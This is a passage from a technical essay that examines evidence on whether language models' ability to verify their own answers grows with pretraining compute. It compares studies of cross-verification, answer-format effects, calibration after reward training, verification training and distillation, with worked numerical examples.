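| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 28.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 13.8% |

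The verifier is the same in the first two rows, but its relative gap triples. In the last row, the better generator also makes subtler errors, and the verifier accepts three quarters of them. Its discrimination, *t* − *f*, has halved, yet its relative gap is still 50% higher than in the first row. The relative gap does not fall back to 9.1% until *f* reaches 0.8.

Song and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their definition if the verifier gives yes-or-no verdicts, accepts at least one answer, and judges enough answers for the observed shares to match *t* and *f*. The calculation covers one question, while their relative gap is an average over many. With fixed acceptance rates, the relative gap rises more and more slowly as *p* grows, so a mix of easy and hard questions has a lower average gap than a set of equally hard questions with the same overall accuracy. With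 *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, the average relative gap is 18.8% if the model's accuracy is 20% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, compared with 20% if its accuracy is 50% on every question.

Questions that the model never or always answers correctly matter more. A question it never answers correctly adds zero to the average, however good the verifier is, because there is no correct answer to keep. A weak model has many such questions, and its average rises as it starts to solve some of them. On a question the model always answers correctly, the definition divides zero by zero, so a researcher has to leave the question out or choose a value for it.

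The ratios of *t* to *f* calculated earlier from Song and colleagues' averages mostly rise with model size, so the published trend is not purely an artefact of this kind. The ratios are all close to 1, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that every model whose scores they plotted, on a scale of 1 to 10, gave its own solutions a 10 more often than any other score.

### Changing the generator and the verifier separately

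To avoid this problem, Song and colleagues had different models judge the same answers in a cross-verification experiment with the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using multiple-choice verification and chain-of-thought scores. The absolute gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute when the generator was fixed. It shrank as the generator's compute increased with the verifier fixed, which they attributed to errors becoming harder to detect.

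The fixed-generator result is better evidence about how well models judge answers than the self-verification trend. Every verifier sees the same answers, so their accuracy, the difficulty of their errors and their style are constant, and a larger gap must come from the verifiers' verdicts.

The two results also help to explain the self-verification scores. Write gap(G, V) for the gap when V judges G's answers, and compare a small model S with a large one L:

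gap(L, L) − gap(S, S) = [gap(S, L) − gap(S, S)] + [gap(L, L) − gap(S, L)].

The first bracket is the effect of having a better judge grade the small model's answers, and the second is the effect of giving that judge the large model's answers instead. With chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K, the absolute gap in self-verification falls from 2.78 points for Qwen-2 1.5B to 2.08 for Qwen-2 72B. If the cross-verification pattern holds for this pair, the 72B model would gain more than 2.78 points when judging the 1.5B model's answers. It would then be the better judge, with a smaller self-verification gap only because its own answers leave less room for improvement. Opposing effects like these probably explain why Song and colleagues found no trend in the absolute gap.

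The absolute gap also depends on accuracy, so it can shrink without the errors becoming subtler. If *t* stayed at 0.9 and *f* at 0.6, the gaps implied by the GSM8K accuracies of Qwen-2 1.5B, 7B and 72B would fall from 10.0 to 6.5 to 5.3 points. The three Llama-2 models are right 12%, 22% and 48% of the time, and with the same acceptance rates their gaps would rise from 4.9 to 7.6 to 10.1 points. So if the gap shrank for Llama-2 generators on GSM8K, their wrong answers must have become harder to tell from their right ones. The Qwen-2 result is much weaker evidence of that.

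Having every verifier grade the same answers doesn't remove differences in how the verifiers were trained. A larger verifier may have trained on better text or more worked corrections, so the omitted-variable bias described earlier applies here unchanged.

An older experiment held the later training fixed instead. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five pretrained OpenAI models on the same kinds of human demonstrations, teaching each to summarize an aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. They paired critics and summarizers of different scales. Larger models wrote helpful critiques more often, but their summaries were harder to critique, even among those in which human labellers had found a flaw. The share of summaries in which labellers found nothing to criticize rose from under 15% for the weakest models to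 over 30% for the strongest. The critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique, so larger models were better at critiquing their own work.

That result is about writing a useful criticism, which is harder than giving a verdict, and it was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition. It is also only loosely about compute. Saunders and colleagues warn that their pretrained models differed in training data, among other things. They measured scale by each model's loss on the fine-tuning data, so a model with better pretraining text would have counted as larger.

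### Fifteen generators and fifteen verifiers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. The team had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o, each judge answers from all 15 models. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning about text. Each model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and the team drew eight of these for judging, half of them correct where possible.

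Strong and weak generators fail on different problems, so simply comparing their errors would confuse how hard an error is to detect with how hard the question is. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly drew one wrong answer per generator, so every verifier faced the same questions and the same number of errors from each generator. They averaged the results over eight draws.

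Even so, the stronger generators' errors were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B (*f* = 0.32) but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B (*f* = 0.83). Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, *t* − *f* could be no higher than 0.17. The pattern was similar in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. Acceptance of correct answers (*t*) changed much less, staying mostly above 0.7 and approaching 1 for the strongest generators.

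To find out why, the team had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as generators improved. Case studies suggested that strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound.

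Similarity between the models and faulty answer keys may also contribute to the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers help less with solutions that resemble their own. Similarity can't explain the same pattern in verifiers from other developers, but faulty keys could explain part of it. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and the generator answers those questions correctly. If the generator's recorded error rate is 40%, one in twenty of its recorded errors is actually correct. If the rate is 4%, half of them are. A verifier that accepts these answers is right, but each acceptance is counted as false. Restricting the test to problems that every model got wrong may make this worse, because even the best model will appear to fail a problem with a faulty key. The surface-error count doesn't show whether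 faulty keys contribute, because correct answers also have few surface errors.

Human marking avoids errors in answer keys. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended advanced mathematics, annotators marked each step of solutions written by three models, and the models then judged their own steps. The models' verdicts matched the annotators' more often than they would have if the models had accepted every step, which would match only when a step was correct. This comparison is less informative when most steps are wrong, because rejecting every step would also do better than accepting every step.

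Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers that were better at solving the problems were generally better at judging answers. They measured judgement by balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate for correct answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it improved at first, then levelled off at about 0.65. The connection exists partly because verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, it had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of cases. This supports treating problem solving as a mediator.

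A model's ability to solve problems can't stand in for its pretraining compute here. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, and the two judged answers about equally well. Yet their estimated pretraining compute is similar. Qwen3-32B is usually quoted as trained on 36 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion, which gives 6.9 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using C ≈ 6 × N × D. All 15 models had also been through post-training, which differed between developers.

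The benefit of a stronger verifier also depends on whose answers it judges. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage narrowed as the generators improved. Both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers on reasoning about text, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. An experiment that uses a weak model's answers may therefore overstate how much extra compute would help a strong model check its own.

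### Judging one's own errors

Testing verifiers on a fixed set of answers misses an effect specific to self-verification. A model that checks its own wrong answer by solving the question again and comparing will probably repeat the mistake, so the two solutions will agree.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. They collected each model's wrong answers from five datasets and had all six models judge them, without revealing which model wrote each one. Their statistical model accounted for some verifiers accepting more answers in general and some generators making more convincing errors. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about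 70% to 90% of its own.

In another test, Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, it gave the same answer or a compatible one. Self-checking may be especially hard with images, because checking a diagnosis often means looking for the same detail again, while an equation can be checked by just substituting a number. All six models were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether models trained with more compute are more or less likely to accept their own errors.

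The effect could distort Song and colleagues' fixed-generator result. When Llama-2 7B generates the answers, the 7B verifier judges its own errors, while the larger verifiers judge another model's. Some of the improvement from 7B to 13B might therefore come from the 13B verifier judging answers it didn't generate. Using answers from a model that isn't among the verifiers would avoid this.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that researchers should measure false acceptance only on the generator's own errors. In its mathematical model, each error has its own probability of acceptance, and the average can hide a group of errors that the verifier almost always accepts. For example, a verifier might accept every error with probability 0.5, or it might always accept half of the errors and never the other half. With one check, *f* is 0.5 in both cases. If an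 answer must pass three independent checks, *f* falls to 0.125 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. A model that consistently misses a few kinds of error would resemble the second case, and testing it on another model's errors might not reveal this.

### Usable verdicts and correctly formatted answers

A verifier also has to state its verdict in a form that a program can read, and small models often struggle with required formats. The effect on the score depends on how researchers treat unreadable verdicts. Take a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5 that gives a readable verdict only 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct, and a generator that is right half the time:

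| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | t | f | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.90 | 0.50 | 64.3% |
| Reject the answer | 0.54 | 0.30 | 64.3% |
| Count half an acceptance | 0.74 | 0.50 | 59.7% |
| Accept the answer | 0.94 | 0.70 | 57.3% |

Lu and colleagues leave out responses without a final answer or verdict in the required box, while Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance. Suppose a larger model judges no better than the small one but always gives a readable verdict. Its filtered accuracy is 64.3%, so it looks 4.6 points better than the small model under the half-acceptance rule and no better if unreadable verdicts are left out. But if a small model fails to follow the format mostly on hard questions, leaving out those responses means its score will come mainly from easy ones.

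Format can also create a gap when the verifier doesn't check the mathematics. When Song and colleagues asked for plain verdicts on GSM8K, they told the verifier to treat an answer as incorrect if it lacked the phrase "The answer is". When they asked for scores, they told it to give the lowest score if a similar phrase was missing, and in the tournament they told it to prefer solutions that had the phrase. Suppose a model finds the right number in 60% of its answers, but omits the phrase from a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones. A marking program that requires the phrase records an accuracy of 54%. A filter that only rejects answers without the phrase raises the accuracy of the remaining answers to 60%. The gap is 6 points, or 13% of the 46 points of possible improvement, about as large as the relative gap published for Llama-3 70B.

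Song and colleagues found that format affected their accuracy figures. When they trained Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B on answers the models had accepted, accuracy rose by more than expected from the gap. They attributed the extra gain to the models learning the required answer format, because the difference between strict and lenient marking disappeared after one round. The models had evidently accepted many badly formatted answers, since otherwise the gap would already have included that improvement. It is unclear how much of the published gap comes from format, or how format affects the trend. Larger models probably omit the required phrase less often, which leaves less to gain, but they may also apply the format rule more reliably.

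If compute makes a base model better at picking up a format from four examples, that helps a developer who needs readable verdicts, but it doesn't mean the model judges answers better. A developer could probably get the same benefit with almost no extra compute by adding question-and-answer text late in pretraining. Format is less of a problem for multiple-choice verification, because that method compares the probabilities of two words and its prompt doesn't mention a required phrase. The relative gap still rose in 13 of 15 steps with that method, so format probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

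## Before-and-after comparisons of post-training

Many developers release a base model and a post-trained version of it. The two share one pretraining run, so they have the same size, pretraining data and pretraining compute, and any difference in how well they check their answers comes from post-training or chance. Comparisons between models of different sizes always have more confounds. But comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't show what more pretraining compute would do, because both had the same amount.

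It can show whether post-training is a serious confounder. Write v₀ for a model's self-verification score before post-training and Δ for the change that post-training brings. Fitted slopes add up, so across models of different sizes

slope of (v₀ + Δ) = slope of v₀ + slope of Δ,

where each slope is per unit of log C. Post-training that adds five points to every model leaves the trend unchanged. If it adds more to the larger models, the trend steepens, and the reason matters. Larger models may gain more from the same post-training, which is an effect of compute. Or the developer may have given them better post-training, which is a confounder.

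Post-training changes both the answers a model writes and how it judges them. Separating the two effects would require cross-verification, in which the base and post-trained models each judge both sets of answers.

### How reward training inflates confidence

The oldest evidence of this kind concerns calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer, looked miscalibrated, but adjusting one number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated again on several tests. The other standard reference, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), includes plots showing that calibration also got worse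 after post-training.

The cause is probably that pretraining and reward training optimise different things. Suppose a group of questions look alike to a model, each has two possible answers, and the model's top answer is right 70% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, and the average penalty is lowest when the model gives its top answer a probability of 70%. Reward training might instead give the model a reward of 1 for each right answer. A model that picks its top answer 70% of the time is then right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while one that always picks it is right in 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability towards 100%, although the top answer is still right only 70% of the time.

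Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best the model can do is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale. If the favourite answer is right with probability *p*, and the model started out calibrated, this gives

new log-odds = log[p / (1 − p)] + (2p − 1)/β.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. When *p* is near 0.5, 2p − 1 is about half of log[p / (1 − p)], so the reward has multiplied the log-odds by roughly 1 + 1/(2β), and dividing by that number nearly undoes the damage. With β = 0.2, T is 3.5:

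| Accuracy of the favourite answer | Confidence after reward training | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.3% | 59.9% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 69.3% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 85.5% |

If the three kinds of question are equally common, temperature scaling reduces the expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.02. The order of the rows never changes, so AUROC is the same before and after. Reward training has made this model badly overconfident but no worse at identifying which of its answers are likely to be right.

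The example assumes that the reward tracks correctness. Human preferences also depend on tone and style. If they favoured assertive answers more on some subjects than on others, reward training could change which answers the model is more confident in, and no single temperature could undo that change.

With only two options, temperature scaling never changes how questions rank by confidence. With more options, it preserves the ranking of options within each question but can change the ranking of questions. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 on another, so it is more confident about the first. At T = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, and it is more confident about the second.

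Calibration can also improve without much change in discrimination. When Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, adding more worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. So a change in calibration after post-training is weak evidence that a model has become better or worse at catching its errors.

### Calibration of sampled answers

The same free-text answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one string doesn't give the model's confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on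 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

One comparison follows Mistral-7B through two stages of post-training. The model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but it was significantly miscalibrated after subsequent direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The base model and both post-trained versions have the same pretraining, so the miscalibration must come from the DPO stage. However, this is only one model, and other DPO runs might do less harm.

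Nakkiran and colleagues explain the pattern by the loss that each stage minimises. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to some two-answer questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining makes such adjustments whenever the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Supervised fine-tuning should preserve calibration because it uses the same loss as pretraining. Preference training uses a different loss, so it may not. Parts of this argument still lack proofs.

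To test the conjecture, researchers trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K questions. Models whose answers were hard to predict tended to be poorly calibrated, as the theory implies. Most of these cases involved step-by-step reasoning, where the model can't predict its answer in advance. Base models that reasoned through GSM8K were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples than that accuracy would justify.

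Reasoning therefore changes calibration even when the weights stay the same, so a before-and-after comparison also has to hold the style of answer fixed. This is hard to do through prompting alone. Some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses.

For base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which served as a proxy for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in larger models, but for multiple-choice probabilities, so the effect of scale seems to depend on the kind of confidence being measured.

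Confidence from repeated sampling is also not quite self-verification, because the model never reads an answer and judges it. Unlike the probabilities in the table, this confidence can stop ranking questions by accuracy when reward training sharpens it. At 99.8% confidence, all 50 samples agree about nine times in ten, so under the same assumptions, questions with 90% and 95% accuracy would usually tie at full confidence. Telling them apart would require sampling again at a higher temperature.

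### The compute trend in chat models

Song and colleagues avoided post-trained models in their main experiments, but repeated some of the work on three post-trained families. On GSM8K, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute for the Llama-2-Chat models, as it did for the base models. The gap did not show this trend for the Qwen-1.5-Chat models on GSM8K or the Qwen-2.5-Instruct models on MATH. The Llama-2 result is weak support for the trend because the family has only three models, and three numbers in random order will be in increasing order one time in six.

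The Qwen-1.5 result is more informative because the base versions were also evaluated on the same test. Their accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 11.3% to 74.6%, but the accuracy of the chat versions did not rise steadily. The pretraining was the same, so post-training must have helped or harmed some sizes more than others. In the notation above, Δ varied with size, so the slope of a line fitted to the chat models would combine the slope from pretraining with the slope of Δ.

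The larger chat models may still have been better at judging answers. The relative gap depends on accuracy, so erratic accuracy alone could break the trend. Song and colleagues also point out that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, already go through a round of self-improvement in post-training. A model that has learned from its own filtered answers may have little left to gain from filtering them again.

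Sudoku gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because post-training barely changed how many puzzles the Qwen-2 models solved. The last column is the ratio of acceptance rates, calculated from the average accuracies as in the earlier section, so it ignores differences between puzzles.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Accuracy after filtering (%) | Relative gap (%) | t / f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
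| 7B, base | 2.09 | 2.02 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| 7B, instruct | 2.16 | 2.29 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| 72B, base | 8.82 | 25.81 | 20.81 | 3.6 |
| 72B, instruct | 8.15 | 31.12 | 26.40 | 5.1 |

Post-training raised the relative gap of the 72B model by 5.6 points, and the ratio of acceptance rates rose too. The model solved slightly fewer puzzles after post-training, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the increase. For the 7B model, post-training made almost no difference. The two models' relative gaps differed by 20.8 points before post-training and 26.2 after, so size mattered much more than post-training on this task. With 288 puzzles, two pairs of models and no confidence intervals, the 5.6 points could be partly noise, but a difference of 20 points probably isn't.

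### Better solvers with less to gain from checking

Lu and colleagues compared many more pairs. Their 37 models include base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes and Qwen3 at five, plus a post-trained Qwen3-32B with no base version in the sample. Post-training improved accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models accepted more of their own correct answers, but they also accepted more of their wrong ones and gained less accuracy from self-verification.

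Some of that fall occurs because a more accurate model has less room to improve. But higher accuracy alone doesn't make a model accept a larger share of its errors, so that part of the result needs another explanation.

A general increase in leniency after post-training is unlikely to be the main cause, because the post-trained models became more useful for checking answers from other model families. More likely, their remaining errors are subtler, or they repeat the same mistakes when they check. Lu and colleagues found that models accept more wrong answers when the solutions resemble their own, which fits the second explanation.

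The improvement with other families' answers may be somewhat overstated. Lu and colleagues treat the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 as separate families, so the "other families" for a Qwen3 base model include the six post-trained Qwen3 models, while those for a post-trained Qwen3 model include the five base models. Answers from a weaker generator leave more room for improvement and probably contain more obvious errors, which favours the post-trained verifier. Using only answers from the 26 models (of 37) outside both Qwen3 groups would avoid the problem.

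Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions of the 21 post-trained models for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek reasoning models, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, post-training moved verification into the solving process, where a separate verdict no longer measures it. A model could then score lower on self-verification because it had become better at checking its work while solving.

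The evidence for this is still limited. It comes from four model families that differ in many other ways, and it excludes their base versions, which would show whether post-training introduced the habit. A phrase such as "wait" also doesn't prove that the model checked anything. Other researchers have found that much of this apparent checking has little effect on the final answer.

These results appear to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that self-verification improves with compute. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models, since the older families in their sample, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained more from checking their own answers. The choice of measure also matters, since Song and colleagues found their trend only in the relative gap, which Lu and colleagues didn't report.

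The comparison also cannot show which part of post-training caused the changes. Lu and colleagues attribute them mainly to reinforcement learning, but the released Qwen models also went through supervised fine-tuning, and the smaller Qwen3 models were trained using the outputs of larger ones.

### Training a small model to check its answers

A more direct test is to train a model to verify its own answers while leaving its earlier training unchanged. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which had already been through post-training.

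At each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program compared them with the reference answers. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which every answer was wrong, then picked 128 answers, half of them correct. The model judged each one several times and received a reward only when its verdict matched the program's. They trained a comparison group of models with the same reinforcement-learning method for the same 1,000 steps, but rewarded those models only for correct solutions.

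Training on verdicts made the 1.5B model much more accurate at judging its own answers during the run, while training on solutions did not. Chen and colleagues also had all the models judge solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training on solutions (%) | After training on verdicts (%) |
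|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

After training on verdicts, the 1.5B model was more accurate than the original 3B model and about two points behind the original 7B model. If all three were pretrained on the same number of tokens, the 7B model had nearly five times as much pretraining compute as the 1.5B model. The 1,000 steps of extra training involved about two million sampled answers and judgements. Even if each had reached the limit of 10,240 tokens, the total would be 21 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 18 trillion usually quoted for Qwen2.5's pretraining.

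This is a problem for anyone who treats verification skill as a sign of pretraining scale. Suppose a researcher compares a 1.5B model with a 7B model from this family, without knowing which of them had been trained to verify. Chen and colleagues' figures imply the following differences:

| Model trained on verdicts | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 7B accuracy (%) | Apparent advantage of the 7B model (points) |
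|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.6 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| Both | 62.3 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| Only the 7B model | 45.6 | 69.5 | 23.9 |
| Only the 1.5B model | 62.3 | 64.5 | 2.2 |

The pretraining compute is the same in every row, but the apparent benefit of the larger model ranges from 2 to 24 points. Even when the developer treats both models alike, the benefit is less than half as large when both have been trained to verify as when neither has.

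The accuracy figures, however, combine the acceptance of correct answers with the rejection of wrong ones, so they depend on how many of the solutions were correct. If 70% were correct, a verifier that accepted everything would score 70% and beat all nine results in the table. The original 1.5B model scored below 50%, which suggests that it tended towards the wrong verdict or often failed to give a readable one. Part of its 16.7-point improvement may therefore come from correcting these problems rather than from recognizing errors better.

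Another experiment is less open to this objection. Chen and colleagues had versions of the 1.5B model answer each question many times, then combined a majority vote with the model's verdicts on its own answers. For the original model, adding the verdicts changed accuracy by between −3.6 and +0.2 points on four benchmarks. For the model trained on verdicts, adding them raised accuracy by 3.4, 1.2 and 1.4 points on three benchmarks and didn't change it on the fourth. Verdicts that carry no information shouldn't raise accuracy except by luck, but these gains are small. The 3.4-point gain is one more correct answer on the 30 problems of AIME25. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the gain is six more correct answers.

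Chen and colleagues report that training on solutions left self-verification unchanged in the 1.5B model and made it worse in the 3B model, but improved it by 4.4 points in the 7B model, nearly as much as training on verdicts did. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that learning to solve problems doesn't improve self-verification. With one result for each size, it is hard to say whether larger models learn to verify from practice at solving.

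Training on verdicts also improved problem solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, models trained on verdicts scored 21.7% at 1.5B, 29.5% at 3B and 38.4% at 7B, while those trained on solutions scored 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The models trained on verdicts also wrote much less, with the 7B model using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions and had the models continue from them. The model trained on verdicts recovered more often than the others.

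Pretraining compute can improve verification by improving problem solving, but better verification can also improve problem solving. A study that controls for problem-solving ability may therefore remove part of the effect of verification training as well as part of the effect of compute.

### Teaching a skill or eliciting it

A defender of the compute explanation can reply that pretraining builds the ability to verify, and post-training only elicits it by teaching the model to use it when asked for a verdict. On this view, the 1.5B model could already recognise many of its errors before post-training, but it scored low because it didn't use that ability when asked.

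The reply would explain how so little extra training could have such a large effect, and it fits several other results. Chen and colleagues' models still ranked by size after they had all learned to verify, as expected if pretraining sets a ceiling. On Sudoku, post-training improved checking in the 72B model, which could already check answers, but did almost nothing for the 7B model, which couldn't. Song and colleagues conclude from the Sudoku results that reasoning and planning abilities from pretraining are crucial for self-improvement.

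This evidence is inconclusive because a larger model may learn more from the same post-training, which would also keep the models in order of size. And Qwen-2's general-purpose post-training probably included little Sudoku checking, so its failure to help the 7B model doesn't show that targeted training would fail too.

The formula for reward training only reweights answers that the original model could already give. This doesn't show that the training is elicitation, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, as in one of Song and colleagues' experiments, the weight of a rewarded answer grows by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, relative to an unrewarded one. If making a one-in-100-million answer likely counts as elicitation, almost nothing would count as teaching. The distinction is useful only if elicitation is defined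 more narrowly, for example as bringing out an ability that the model already shows on some other test or when given a few examples.

The reply also weakens some of the evidence for the compute explanation. If the 1.5B model's score before training is a poor measure of what it could do, the same may be true of the base models in Song and colleagues' charts. Their trend could then mean that larger models more readily display the ability when given only a few examples in the prompt, rather than that they have more of it. Pretraining compute might still improve verification, but researchers would have to test this on models that had all received the same thorough verification training.

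To tell the two views apart, a researcher could measure the 1.5B model's AUROC before training, using the probability it gives to "correct" rather than its stated verdict. If the AUROC is already close to that of the trained model, training has mostly moved a threshold or fixed the format, and elicitation is the better description. If it starts near 0.5, and training raises it but other prompts don't, the model has probably learned something new.

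The amount of training needed also helps show whether the ability came from pretraining. Chen and colleagues' 1,000 steps gave the model up to 128,000 labelled answers to judge, which is enough to teach a good deal. If a small fraction of that training would work nearly as well, the ability was probably there already. Transfer to other subjects is another test, because their training and benchmarks were all mathematical. If the training brought out a general ability built in pretraining, the model should also get better at checking code or logic puzzles, but it should not if it only learned cues about mathematical errors.

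The most direct test of the role of compute would apply identical verification training to checkpoints from different stages of one model's pretraining. The checkpoints would have the same number of parameters, so model size couldn't explain any difference in their scores. If later checkpoints reached higher scores however long the verification training lasted, pretraining would be limiting how well the model could learn to verify. Most of the skill would have come from post-training if the early checkpoints caught up.

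## Models trained by larger teachers

Chen and colleagues used labels from a program to teach small models to check answers, but developers often use a larger model as the teacher. This makes the student's pretraining compute hard to measure. It also leaves open whether the student learns to check answers or only to write as if it were checking them.

### How a student learns from a teacher

One form of distillation replaces the single correct next token of ordinary pretraining with the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the loss for a context c as

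loss = −Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c),

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the context contains a solution followed by a question about whether it is correct, and the teacher gives 70% to "Correct" and 30% to "Incorrect". The student is trained to match these probabilities, so it learns the teacher's confidence as well as its verdict. The student can also learn to judge answers from ordinary text. If a passage contains a sum with a wrong digit, the teacher gives that digit a low probability, and the student learns to do the same.

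In the other form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss. If the teacher writes "Correct" for 70% of solutions like this one, the student's best prediction is again 70%. Both methods therefore train the student toward the same probabilities if developers use everything the teacher writes, though a single word carries less information than a full set of probabilities. Selecting only some of the text changes the target. For example, if developers keep only the teacher's most likely verdict, all of these solutions are labeled "Correct" and the student's best prediction becomes 100%.

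Selecting solutions by their final answer can have a similar effect. For example, a teacher might write 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, and end each with a check. Suppose these checks approve 78 of the correct solutions and 8 of the wrong ones. After the developer discards the wrong solutions, 78 of the remaining 80 checks are approvals, so a student can imitate them almost perfectly by approving everything. Corrections in the middle of a solution are more instructive, because the student has to recognise the preceding mistake to predict where the teacher will write "wait, that's wrong".

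Some developers use both methods. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes small student models that first train on responses from their teachers. The students then write their own responses, and training moves their token probabilities closer to the teachers'. This second phase, on-policy distillation, seems well suited to self-verification because the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on mistakes the student itself makes.

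However, on-policy distillation may be slow to correct confident mistakes. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard version of the method shrinks the updates to tokens the student is already confident in. The update to a token's score is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the student's probability for that token. For example, if the teacher gives "Correct" half the probability that the student does, the update is 30 times smaller when the student's probability is 99% than when it is 70%. A student that approves its own wrong answers with near certainty would therefore get very little correction.

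### Learning to check or learning to sound careful

Most research on distilled reasoning models describes their behavior, which is weaker evidence than measuring how well they judge answers. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on solutions written by R1, its large reasoning model. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies internal features for self-reflection and verification in the 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions that the original Qwen models seem to lack. The original had a feature for the word "wait", but manipulating it didn't make the model correct itself more often. The distilled models therefore probably learned more than the word itself, but this doesn't show that their checks separate right answers from wrong ones.

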